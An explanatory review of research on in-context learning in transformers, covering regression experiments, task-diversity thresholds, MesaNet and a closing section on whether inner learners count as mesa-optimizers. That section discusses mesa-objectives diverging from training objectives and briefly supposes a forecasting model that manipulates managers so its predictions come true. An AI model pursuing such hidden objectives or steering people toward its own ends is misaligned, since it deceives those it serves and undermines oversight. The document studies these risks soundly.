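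A transformer can run a real learning algorithm and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes experiments by Hill and colleagues in which transformers trained on regression failed when the distribution of prompts changed. They take this as a sign that the transformers had memorised features of their training data instead of learning least squares. The failure is evidence against a general least-squares algorithm, but a gradient step with a built-in step size tuned to the training distribution also fails in this situation.

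### What do language models do?

*From Words to Numbers* (2024) reports that pretrained language models are also capable of regression when given examples in context, but describes the extent to which they use gradient descent as a matter of debate.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed comparison in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*. They gave twelve language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, sequences from hidden Markov models. In such a sequence, a hidden state changes at random from step to step, and each state produces visible symbols with its own probabilities, so a good forecast depends on working out the hidden state. The researchers tested 75 versions of the problem with up to 4,096 symbols of context.

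With longer contexts, the language models' forecasts generally approached those of an ideal predictor that knows all the probabilities. No single algorithm matched the models' forecasts across every version and context length, but three kinds came close. Two predict the next symbol from the last few, using a formula fitted by gradient descent or a similar method. The third estimates how often short runs of symbols occur and uses these estimates to track the hidden state. Dai and colleagues ruled out a well-known method that repeatedly re-estimates all the hidden probabilities, because it learned much faster from short contexts than the language models did.

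Changing the activations along small sets of directions affected the models' forecasts. These directions differed between versions of the problem, which suggests that a model uses different methods for different data. Some information about the sequence was readable in early layers, although later layers didn't use it.

Some evidence from language models also conflicts with the Bayesian account. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Falck and colleagues showing that these models violate the martingale condition. This condition requires a learner's current forecast to equal the average of its possible next forecasts, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. The coin learner from earlier satisfies it. After one head, its forecast of heads is 2/3. The next toss will change this to 3/4 if it lands heads or 1/2 if it lands tails, and the weighted average,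 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2, is again 2/3. A model that violates the condition can't be doing exact Bayesian averaging, although it may still approximate it.

For tasks like naming a country's capital, recognition is the most natural explanation. The model already knows the capitals, so the examples only have to show which fact about the country to give. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal representation of the task in Llama-3-8B. They tested 34 such relations, with twelve examples in each prompt. The model answered 66.0% of the questions correctly with good examples and 40.0% when the examples were corrupted, for instance by shuffling the answers.

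Tang and colleagues then copied part of the activations from a run with good examples into a run with corrupted ones. Copying 73 of the 4,096 directions raised accuracy to 60.5%, while copying all the others had no effect. When they copied the same 73 directions from a run on a different relation, the model gave the answer for that relation in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% when they copied 73 random directions.

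This suggests that a compact signal controls much of the behaviour, but the signal may not represent the task. Tang and colleagues copied activations at layer 30 of a 32-layer model, between two runs that asked about the same subject, such as the same country. By that layer the model may already have found the answer, so the 73 directions could encode "Paris" rather than "name the capital". Copying activations at earlier layers had little effect, which fits this explanation. Tang and colleagues say that their results don't recover the full mechanism.

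### An optimiser built in on purpose

If transformers do solve small optimisation problems as they run, a layer designed to solve such problems directly might do better. The 2023 work on next-item prediction included a first version of such a layer, called the mesa-layer. A network with one ordinary attention layer and one mesa-layer did better than every other network in those experiments. But the mesa-layer had to process a sequence one item at a time. In language models with about 400 million weights, it made training roughly ten times slower and predictions clearly worse.

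Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, fixed these problems, and the machine-learning conference ICLR published the work in 2026. Leaving out the parts that let the layer forget old items, it computes

$$G\,(H+\Lambda)^{-1}q, \qquad G=\sum_i v_i k_i^\top, \quad H=\sum_i k_i k_i^\top$$

Linear attention computes only G times q. The mesa-layer also divides by H + Λ, where H is the squared size of the keys and Λ is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. In the earlier example, ignoring Λ, this gives 10/5 × 3 = 6 for the first pair of points and 20/10 × 3 = 6 for the second. The layer adapts to the size of the inputs, which a gradient step with a built-in step size can't do.

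Von Oswald and colleagues trained models with a billion weights on 50 billion word pieces, using the same data and overall design for each and changing only the type of layer. MesaNet had an average perplexity of 13.79, compared with 13.87 for Gated DeltaNet, the next best of the standard recurrent models. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word piece, so lower is better. Gated DeltaNet also learns from its context, but takes only one gradient step for each new item. These are scores on three groups of tests:

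| Test | Gated DeltaNet | MesaNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that needs distant context | 44.8 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| Recalling facts from the context | 39.5 | 41.8 | 52.3 |
| Unscrambling words after 100 examples | 8.9 | 10.1 | 7.0 |

MesaNet's lead over Gated DeltaNet is small. MesaNet predicted the first few hundred word pieces of a text better than the transformer did, but the transformer was better at predicting later ones and at translation. Unlike the transformer, MesaNet needs no more memory as the text gets longer.

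The main drawback is the amount of computation. The layer computes its solution in repeated rounds, up to 30 in the main experiments, and each round takes about as many calculations as a linear attention layer. Stopping once the answer was accurate enough reduced the average to about nine rounds without making predictions worse. Training speed was still competitive because the calculations run well in parallel.

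The transformer's large lead in recall suggests that ordinary attention does more than fit a linear model. A transformer keeps every earlier item and can look up any one of them, while the mesa-layer compresses them all into two matrices of fixed size.

MesaNet's developers also have only partial control over what it learns in context. They chose the optimisation method and the squared-error form of the objective, but outer training still determines the keys and values, and therefore what each layer predicts and from which inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues found that these prediction problems differed widely within the same model. Some stayed equally easy to solve throughout a text, while others became harder.

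## When does training produce a general learner, and when a store of memorised tasks?

A transformer may fit a rule to the examples in its prompt, or it may recognise which of its training tasks they came from. Only the first reliably gives the right answer on a new task, so it matters which one a training run produces and whether anyone can predict it.

### Two predictors

Suppose every training sequence comes from one of two lines through the origin, with slopes 0.5 and 2 and noise of variance σ² = 0.25 in the answers. The *memorising predictor* allows only those two slopes. It averages them, weighting each slope wᵢ by how well it fits the examples (xⱼ, yⱼ):

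$$\hat w = \sum_i p_i w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i x_j)^2\Bigr)$$

The *generalising predictor* allows every slope. It assumes that the training slopes came from a wider distribution, here a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that new slopes will come from there too. The result is the Bayesian average over slopes from the earlier comparison of methods, also called ridge regression, now with less noise:

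$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_j x_j y_j}{\sum_j x_j^2 + \sigma^2}$$

| Examples | True slope | Memorising estimate | Generalising estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) and (2, 4) | 2, seen in training | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| (1, 1.5) and (2, 3) | 1.5, new | 2.00 | 1.43 |

With more examples from the new line, the generalising estimate approaches 1.5, while the memorising estimate stays at 2. Both predictors follow Bayes' rule and differ only in their priors.

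The memorising predictor has the lowest possible training loss, so if training always found the optimum, any model trained on a fixed list of tasks would memorise the list. Memorising and general learning didn't conflict in the coin experiments, because every sequence came from a fresh coin.

### How many tasks does it take?

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) deliberately set up the conflict. Each task was a random linear function of eight inputs, and each sequence held up to 16 noisy examples. They fixed a list of tasks before training, drew every training sequence from that list, and then tested the transformer on new functions as well. Their main model had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences.

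With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new functions. As the number of tasks grew, it did better on new functions than the memorising predictor could, and with 32,768 tasks it was about as accurate as ridge regression. Each task had by then appeared in about 3,900 different sequences, so the transformer had been trained extensively on these tasks.

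This improvement was gradual, so Raventós and colleagues located a threshold another way, by training on more sequences from the same list of tasks. With shorter lists, the extra training encouraged memorising, as one would expect. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks the effect reversed, and extra training brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, although memorising would have given a lower training loss.

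Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer was just blurring tasks together because there were too many to tell apart. They blurred the memorising predictor's tasks by whatever amount worked best on new functions, and the transformer still did better.

The threshold depends on the model and the problem. It was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a smaller transformer, and making that transformer deeper or wider raised it. Penalising large weights lowered it but also reduced accuracy somewhat. Doubling the number of inputs from 8 to 16, and again to 32, roughly doubled the threshold each time. The threshold therefore grew much more slowly than the number of tasks needed to cover the space of linear functions densely, which grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

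### How different must the tasks be?

A long list of training tasks may still contain only similar ones. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, therefore varied how widely the tasks were spread. Each task was a linear function of ten inputs, which one can picture as an arrow with ten coordinates. They gave all arrows the same length, trained each transformer only on arrows within a certain angle of a fixed direction, and tested it on arrows at every angle up to 180°.

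Transformers trained on a region of less than about 120° did well inside that region and worse outside it. Those trained on a larger region did about equally well everywhere. When the answers were noisy, this change happened at about 135°.

In ten dimensions, arrows within 120° of a given direction make up about 94% of all possible arrows, so the training data for these transformers covered most of the space. But the most distant test arrows were at least 55° from any training arrow. In three dimensions the same angle covers only 75% of the space, yet the transition came at about the same angle, so coverage alone doesn't explain the transition. A Bayesian predictor with the training tasks as its prior could at best have picked the nearest arrow in the training region, and transformers trained only on arrows within 45° did better than that.

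Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 transformers, varying the spread of the training tasks and their number, from 4 to 2,048. With too few tasks, a transformer did badly even on new tasks from the region it was trained on. Many tasks from a narrow region produced a specialist that handled new tasks only within that region, while many tasks from a wide region produced a general learner. Within its region, the specialist needed fewer examples than least squares.

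Even the general learner was tested on only one kind of change, since all the tests used linear functions and the same distribution of inputs. Goddard and colleagues point to other experiments in which transformers failed because the inputs or the kind of function had changed, or because the test tasks were orthogonal to every training task.

*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact formula for how much a mismatch between training and use worsens performance in a simplified linear attention model with many inputs. A rougher measure is the variance of the test tasks in each direction divided by the variance of the training tasks in that direction, averaged over all directions.

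Suppose the training tasks have variance 4 in one direction and 1 in another. If the test tasks have the same variances, the measure is 1. If the variances are swapped, it is (1/4 + 4/1)/2, or about 2.1. If the test tasks vary only in the first direction, with the same total variance of 5, it is (5/4 + 0)/2, or about 0.6. So a model can do better on a narrow set of tasks that vary only in the direction where the training tasks varied most than on new tasks drawn from the training distribution.

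The full formula also accounts for noise, context length and the number of tasks. In a two-layer transformer with softmax attention, the formula's mismatch term had a rank correlation of 0.99 with test error, compared with 0.96 for the rougher measure and only 0.39 for a standard measure of similarity.

The formula implies that adding more training tasks can increase the error on test tasks that match them poorly. It also implies that training on exactly the distribution expected in use isn't always best. When there are few training tasks, it can help to concentrate them in the most important directions, because the model then learns a few directions well instead of many poorly. Letey and colleagues showed both effects in the simplified model, and whether they also occur in a real model would need to be checked.

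### Four circuits and two thresholds

None of this explains what changes inside the network. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the circuits in a two-layer transformer trained on Markov chains. Each chain is a table that gives the probabilities of the next symbol after each of ten symbols. They sampled a fixed number of tables and generated each training sequence from one of them.

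The transformer used four methods, depending on the number of chains and how long it had trained:

| Method | What it takes from the sequence | How it forecasts the next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Count symbols | How often each symbol has appeared | Repeats those frequencies |
| Count pairs | What has followed the current symbol so far | Repeats those frequencies |
| Recognise the chain from symbols | How often each symbol has appeared | Uses the stored table that fits |
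| Recognise the chain from pairs | How often each pair has appeared | Uses the stored table that fits |

In the sequence A B A B A, counting symbols gives A a 60% chance of coming next, while counting adjacent pairs forecasts B. Both counting methods work on chains that weren't in training. The methods that recognise a stored chain need fewer symbols to forecast well, but only for the chains that are stored.

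The model counts pairs using two attention layers. The first records, at each symbol's position, which symbol came before it. The second finds the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages them. This is an induction head, the kind of component that completes repeated pairs of words in language models.

To recognise a chain from pairs, the network encodes each neighbouring pair of symbols as a list of numbers λ and averages these lists over the whole sequence. A later block, ψ, combines the average with the current symbol sₙ to produce the forecast:

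$$\varphi = \frac{\lambda(s_0, s_1) + \lambda(s_1, s_2) + \dots + \lambda(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}, \qquad \text{forecast} = \psi(s_n, \varphi)$$

Gibson and colleagues tested this by taking φ from a sequence generated by one chain and inserting it while the transformer read a sequence generated by another. The transformer then applied the first chain's table to the current symbol of the second sequence, so φ must identify the chain rather than just contain a finished forecast. This makes the result easier to interpret than the late-layer copying in Llama-3-8B.

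All the transformers began by counting symbols. Those trained on fewer than about 94 chains then learned to recognise the chains, while those trained on more abruptly started to count pairs. The threshold exists because storing chains takes longer when there are more of them, whereas learning to count pairs takes about the same time however many there are. Whichever circuit predicts well first gets a larger influence on the output, which weakens the gradient that would improve the other.

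Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing the learning of the pair-counting circuit, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of the chain, which makes memorising faster, raised the threshold about tenfold. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random starting weights. In 64 runs with 94 chains that differed only in these weights, some networks soon learned to count pairs and others still had not after 50,000 steps.

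Above the first threshold, the transformer may not keep counting pairs. With several hundred chains, it first generalised and later memorised. The switch took longer as the number of chains grew, and Gibson and colleagues extrapolate from the switching times that it would never happen above roughly 7,000 chains. Another estimate of this second threshold, based on the fraction of chains that the transformer memorised, gives about 5,000, so it is safer to say "several thousand" than to rely on an exact figure.

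The second threshold probably reflects a limit on how many tables the network can store and retrieve. In a simplified version of the recognition circuit, this limit grew roughly exponentially with the length of φ, for φ of up to about 100 numbers. Removing one layer from the block that turns φ into a forecast cut the limit tenfold.

The same stripped-down circuit also made good forecasts for new chains, without an induction head, when there were enough training chains and φ had at least about 100 numbers, which is enough to hold a full ten-by-ten table of probabilities. Finding a recognition circuit in a model therefore does not prove that the model has only memorised its tasks.

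### Why an ability can appear and then fade

Researchers call it *transience* when a model starts to learn from its context and then stops as training continues. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, using the same handwritten characters as Chan and colleagues. In each sequence, a two-layer network saw two labelled characters and had to label a third, another drawing of one of the two. Each character again kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either read the label from the context or remember it.

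The researchers swapped the labels to test whether the network was reading the examples or relying on stored pairings. For example, if training always paired character X with label 24 and character Y with label 25, the test shows X with 25 and Y with 24, then asks about X. A network that reads the examples answers 25, and one that relies on the stored pairing answers 24. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network's answers shifted from following the examples to following the stored pairings.

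The network ended up using the pairing stored in its weights, but only if the right label appeared somewhere in the context. When the label was missing, the network did barely better than chance.

Both methods used the second layer to copy a label from the context to the output, but they differed in the first layer. When the network learned from the examples, the first layer linked each label to the character shown before it. Later, it processed each label on its own, and the second layer matched the query to the label paired with it in training. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining the second layer from the end of training with first layers from earlier stages. Except at the very beginning of training, each combination behaved as the whole network had at the stage its first layer came from.

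The two methods compete for the first layer, but they also help each other. Singh and colleagues trained a network on sequences with reshuffled labels, which it could solve only by reading the examples, and progress stalled for a long time. When they gave it the finished second layer from the ordinary run, it learned quickly. Even a second layer from a network that had only needed stored pairings could help, provided it came from the middle of that network's training. The slow method seems to build a part that the fast method needs, but if the slow method is already complete, the fast one never appears.

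This suggested a way to prevent the fading. In the ordinary data, the context contained a different drawing of the same character, which makes matching harder. When Singh and colleagues used the identical drawing, reading the examples worked as well as using the stored pairings, and the network kept reading them. They saw the same in a 12-layer transformer, but this evidence is weaker because the ability had only partly faded in the comparison run.

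### Fit against complexity

Singh and colleagues explain one case in detail, but they don't predict when the switch will happen with other data. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) propose a formula for this in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They treat a transformer's output as a blend of the memorising and generalising predictors, and training as a gradual change in the blend. Early on, a preference for simple solutions favours the generalising predictor, which doesn't need to store a list of tasks. As evidence builds up, the memorising predictor's better fit counts for more.

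After an amount of training N on D tasks, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

Here ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. The last term is the difference in complexity, log 2 × (K_Mᵝ − K_Gᵝ), where K_M and K_G are the sizes of the two predictors' code and data after compression. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to real transformers. The memorising predictor M and the generalising predictor G then contribute to the forecast *h* in these shares:

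$$h = \sigma(\eta)\,M + \bigl(1-\sigma(\eta)\bigr)\,G, \qquad \sigma(\eta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔL = 0.1 and the complexity term is 20. After 10,000 steps η is −10, and memorising contributes almost nothing. At 40,000 steps memorising and generalising contribute equally, and by 50,000 memorising contributes 91%. If a longer list of tasks doubles the complexity term and halves ΔL, the point of equal contribution moves to 640,000 steps, sixteen times as late. A moderate increase in the number of tasks can therefore look like a sharp threshold when training time is fixed.

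Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, classification, and urns, where the model estimates the proportions of different balls from a series of draws. They fitted the three constants to some combinations of training length and number of tasks, and report almost perfect predictions for the other combinations too. Across 72 sets of such combinations, the formula on average explained 97% of the variation in the transformers' regression outputs, had a rank correlation of 0.97 with their urn outputs, and had an agreement score of 0.92 in classification. These averages seem to include the combinations used for fitting, so they may overstate the formula's accuracy on unseen runs. They also cover only sequences from the training tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave the behaviour of the blend on new tasks for later work.

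The formula fits Singh and colleagues' remedy, because if reading the examples works as well as memory, ΔL is zero and the switch never happens. But the formula doesn't account for chance, or for one circuit helping another to form. It predicts a single outcome for each N and D, whereas Gibson and colleagues' runs with 94 chains had different outcomes.

Studies also disagree about what longer training does when the list of tasks is long. Raventós and colleagues concluded that, above their threshold, more training only strengthens generalisation. In the urn experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues saw transformers trained on many tasks drift slowly towards memorising, which suggests that the threshold depends partly on when training stops. Gibson and colleagues' capacity limit would allow both results, because models would drift towards memorising below the limit but not above it. Much longer runs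 above the estimated limit would help to settle this, though no finite run can show that a model will never switch to memorising.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Developers can give a language model new information by putting it in the prompt or by fine-tuning, which means training the weights further. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on the same information, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

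One dataset described fictional celebrities. A training sentence might name a person and then say which film they directed, while the test gave the description and asked for the name. With all the training data in its prompt, the model was nearly perfect. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The fine-tuned model always chose names it had seen at the end of training sentences, so it had failed to reverse the facts and had also learned a misleading pattern.

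Other tests gave smaller differences on reversals. With made-up words, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon", models still did better with the facts in the prompt than after fine-tuning, and they did much better on syllogisms. Lampinen and colleagues also built a network of facts about 110 categories, based on real animals and objects but with invented names. There, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals, probably because related facts pointed to the same answer. When training contained only one fact about a category, putting the facts in the prompt hardly helped.

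Lampinen and colleagues closed the gap by having a model read the training documents in its context and write down what followed from them, then adding these inferences to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model often did better than the one with the documents in its prompt. The original documents already implied everything in the added text, but ordinary fine-tuning had not enabled the model to use it.

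These results come from one model and mostly from nonsense words, which may have made reasoning over long prompts harder. For the largest sets, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents. Still, the results are good evidence that the inner learner and the outer training process can produce different conclusions from the same text. A developer who checks how a model handles a fact in its prompt can't assume it will handle the fact the same way after fine-tuning, or the reverse.

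### What carries over to large models?

In small models, most effects have a fairly predictable direction. More tasks and a wider spread of tasks favour a general learner. Longer training favours memorising, at least below some number of tasks. A larger network also tends to favour memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the penalty on complexity shrank as they widened part of the transformer. But widening Raventós and colleagues' main model did not move its threshold, and going from two layers to ten did not change the angle at which Goddard and colleagues' transformers began to generalise.

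The number of training tasks needed for generalisation doesn't carry over from one set-up to another. Goddard and colleagues' transformers generalised across the whole space with 2,048 regression tasks, while Raventós and colleagues put their main model's threshold above 16,000. Hochreiter and colleagues' LSTM generalised from only 128 quadratics. Part of the difference comes from the standard each group used, since approximating a function is easier than matching the best possible method. To predict how a new set-up will behave, researchers have to run small versions of it first and refit the constants.

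Raventós and colleagues say that nobody has a good way to divide the web text used to train language models into tasks and measure their diversity. Goddard and colleagues could measure the similarity of two linear functions by the angle between them, but there is no obvious equivalent for tasks such as translating a sentence and fixing a bug. Without measures of task diversity and similarity, a developer can't tell which side of a threshold a language model is on.

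Real text also breaks an assumption in much of the theory, which treats the examples in a prompt as independent. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, worked out what happens when neighbouring inputs resemble each other. If the query is unrelated to them, ℓ correlated examples are worth only

$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell$$

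independent ones, where ρ is the variance of the noise and k₂ measures the correlation, starting from 1 when there is none. With k₂ = 3 and little noise, 100 examples are worth about 34. But if the query resembles the examples too, the error falls, and it falls much more with softmax attention than with the linear attention that most of the exact theory describes.

The effect of scale is also uncertain. Larger networks can store more tasks, which should favour memorising, but in Singh and colleagues' experiments the ability to learn from context faded much more slowly in the larger model. A frontier model also trains on far more varied data than any of these networks. Nobody has shown how these effects combine, and the result may differ between tasks. The same model could recognise a common exercise from its training and still infer the rule behind an unusual one.

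## Is an inner learner a mesa-optimizer?

Much of the safety interest in inner learners comes from the idea that they might pursue objectives of their own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard terms for discussing this idea. Its definition of a *mesa-optimizer* is narrow enough that a model can learn from experience without meeting it.

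### An optimiser inside the model

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights for ones with a low loss. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimiser, because a person did the search that produced its design. So whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, and good results alone don't show that it is one.

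The *base optimizer* is the outer training process, and the *base objective* is the criterion it uses, such as the loss or the total reward. If the trained model is itself an optimizer, it is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the criterion it uses when it runs is its *mesa-objective*. Developers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is a product of training, so the two may differ. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network running a certain kind of algorithm and doesn't imply a separate agent inside it.

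Hubinger and colleagues chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". A *meta-optimizer* is a system whose task is to produce or tune optimizers, such as a program that searches for new reinforcement learning rules. A mesa-optimizer arises when a system has some other task and search turns out to help with it. This distinction is close to the one between deliberate and spontaneous meta-learning, which helps explain why some people soon treated spontaneous meta-learning and mesa-optimization as the same thing.

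There was no clear example of a mesa-optimizer in 2019. Hubinger and colleagues thought that Wang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues had come closest to producing one, by training agents that learn from reward while their weights stay fixed. But Shah objected that the behaviour of these agents doesn't reveal whether they search. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires search, so behaviour alone can't show that the agents are mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues also expected it to be hard to tell whether a given model is one, because researchers can interpret neural networks only partly and "optimiser" has no precise general definition.

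### Why training might produce a search, or not

The main reason to expect mesa-optimizers is the diversity of tasks. Searching at run time for a good action in the current situation is easier than finding rules during training that work in every situation the model will meet. A few simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe. Chess has far too many positions for that, and the best chess programs of 2019 relied on a hand-coded tree search. Hubinger and colleagues thought that an ordinary network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn a similar search.

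A search procedure can also be shorter than the list of behaviours it replaces. Suppose a model receives a map of a long, complicated maze and has to output a path through it. Listing every turn takes a lot of information, whereas a general path-finding program is short. If training is strongly biased towards short descriptions, it might produce a program that can solve any maze, even though the training data contained only one.

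Memory should help too, because a model that can store intermediate results can spread a long calculation over many steps. Predicting people might also help, because people look for ways to reach their goals. A model that predicts them well may need machinery for reasoning about optimisation, which it could also use for its own task.

However, gradient descent moves in small steps, and nearly every step has to reduce the loss. A partial search algorithm may be no better than none, in which case training might never reach a complete one. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem *reachability*. Limits on run time also make search less likely, since a network with little time to compute its answer can't compare many options and does better with rules worked out during training.

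*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) attributes the expectation of explicit search to a human preference for programs that are short and easy to understand, and notes that such programs often need a lot of computation. A network of a given size does about the same amount of computation whatever its weights are, so a short program that needs more computation has little advantage in training.

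In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger argued that a strict limit on run time would not also prevent inner learners. If there are enough tasks of the form "classify this image according to these examples", a table of stored answers becomes slower and bulkier than a single learning algorithm that handles them all. A commenter objected that designers use learning only when nobody knows the right rules, so the fastest program would contain good rules for each kind of task and no learning procedure. The reply gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where it is hard to see what stored rules could beat something like gradient descent. The objection seems stronger for a short list of familiar tasks than for a very large and varied one.

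### A toy model of the trade-off

Hubinger and colleagues also express the argument from diversity as a formula. They measure optimisation in bits, and each bit halves the number of policies (rules for choosing actions) still under consideration. Training supplies P bits in total, and the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Building a model that contributes x bits of its own at run time takes f(x) bits of training.

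The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning the model's fixed behaviour, and training has to divide them among the N situations. At run time, by contrast, the model can apply all x bits to the situation it is in. The best choice of x is therefore

$$x^* = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_x \; \frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose that P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x². Each additional bit at run time then takes about 20x bits of training. Spread across all N situations, those training bits would otherwise have given each one 20x/N bits. The extra run-time bit is therefore a net gain as long as 20x is less than N, so the best x is N/20, up to a maximum of 10, where the inner optimiser uses all 1,000 bits of training.

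| Kinds of situation (N) | Best x | Training bits spent on the inner optimiser | Total bits per situation | Total with no inner optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 250 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 5 |

With 20 kinds of situation, the inner optimiser makes almost no difference. With 200, all the training effort goes into building it, and it doubles the total.

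The weakest assumption is that every situation needs a completely different policy. If the 200 situations fell into 20 groups and one policy worked for each whole group, training would divide its effort by only 20, and the best x would drop from 10 to 1. Situations also have no obvious count, because the same environment can look uniform at one level of detail and varied at another. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that the cost f(x) doesn't depend on N, and they note that a real model's computing power would limit x. Finally, the formula assumes that training finds the best split, so it leaves out the problem of reachability.

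For inner learners, it matters more that the model measures only how far the options narrow at run time, not how they narrow. In the bandit where only one of two arms gives a reward, an agent can try one arm, then stay if it is rewarded and switch if it isn't. By following this simple rule, the agent settles on one of two policies, "keep pulling left" or "keep pulling right", which is one bit of optimisation at run time without any search. The formula therefore supports the prediction that diverse environments produce models that adapt at run time, which the meta-learning experiments bear out, but it gives no particular reason to expect these models to adapt by searching.

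### Does learning count as searching?

The link between spontaneous meta-learning and mesa-optimization goes back to the summer of 2019. In its *August 2019 Newsletter*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, said that Ortega and colleagues' report independently discussed mesa-optimization under the heading of "spontaneous meta-learning". In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, published that September, Hubinger also treated the two terms as names for one phenomenon.

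A commenter on Hubinger's post was puzzled because Ortega and colleagues had shown that training on a single stream of data can be equivalent to training on many separate sequences, but the commenter hadn't seen them discuss whether the trained model itself carries out a search. The respondent agreed that the proof didn't address this, but argued that Ortega and colleagues were making the broader point that a model can learn a learning algorithm without being given an explicit meta-learning task. The respondent said this is exactly the concern about mesa-optimization, because a learning algorithm is a type of search or optimisation algorithm.

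The coin predictor that counts heads and tails shows what is wrong with the last step. Its forecasts improve with experience, so it is running a learning algorithm, but it only adds 1 to a count and divides, without ever comparing one possible bias with another.

One can describe its forecast as the solution to an optimisation problem. After two heads and one tail, for example, the forecast is 3/5, which is the value of *p* that minimises

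$$-3\log p - 2\log(1-p)$$

The predictor doesn't contain this expression, though, or search for its minimum. It gives the best answer because something else optimised it beforehand, just as a bottle cap keeps water in because someone designed it to.

Intuitions about bandit agents are less settled. In a discussion of Scholl's *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* (2020), one commenter listed a bandit algorithm's updates to its value estimates as a probably harmless kind of search, but added that they wouldn't normally be called "search".

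A weaker version of the 2019 reply holds up. Some learning algorithms, including gradient descent, are searches, so a model that spontaneously acquires a learning algorithm might acquire one that searches. Whether it has done so depends on its internal workings, and Ortega and colleagues' argument does not settle that question.

### A gradient step for one fixed loss

In-context regression is a harder case because von Oswald and colleagues found transformers whose layers match steps of gradient descent. They called the mechanism in next-item predictors a mesa-optimizer. In the earlier three-layer example, each layer brings the estimated slope closer to the correct value. If the outer training process counts as a search because it moves step by step towards a lower loss, it is hard to deny that the layers' computation counts as one too.

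It is unclear whether the transformer represents an objective. In an online debate about this work, one participant distinguished a program that can differentiate any function it is given from a program that computes one fixed function, which happens to be the derivative of something. Gradient descent software is the first kind, so a developer can give it a different loss to minimise, whereas a linear attention layer can compute only the gradient step for squared error.

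A small change to the loss makes the limitation visible. Take the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) again, with a step size of 0.4 and a slope that starts at zero. One step on the squared error gives a slope of 2. Suppose a developer would rather minimise the absolute error, meaning the size of the error without squaring it. Its gradient depends only on whether each prediction is too high or too low, so one step gives

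$$\frac{0.4}{2}\,(1\times 1 + 1\times 2) = 0.6$$

If both answers double, to 4 and 8, the step on the squared error doubles to 4, while the step on the absolute error stays at 0.6. The layer multiplies each answer by a constant, so its output must double too, and no choice of constant can make it minimise absolute error. The examples in a prompt can change which line fits best, but not the error measure that defines the best fit.

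The participant who drew this distinction argued that calling such a circuit an optimiser is uninformative, because for any program one can invent a function that is highest when the program does whatever it does, and then say that the program optimises it. Requiring that the objective can change rules out this trick. But another participant pointed out that this requirement has no sharp boundary. A transformer might switch between three losses depending on its prompt, or someone might be able to switch the loss by editing a single weight, and it isn't obvious how much one can edit before the result is a different circuit. It is probably best to treat *retargetability*, the ease of giving a system a new objective, as a matter of degree, and the regression layer has very little of it.

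Most of the worry about mesa-optimizers concerns objectives that rank outputs by their effects on the world. A regressor's objective measures how well a line fits the numbers in its context, and doesn't depend on what happens after the model gives its answer. Suppose a company uses a model to forecast its sales. A model that only fits past data will output the continuation that fits best. A model whose objective was for its forecasts to come true might instead output a forecast that would lead managers to act in a way that fulfilled it.

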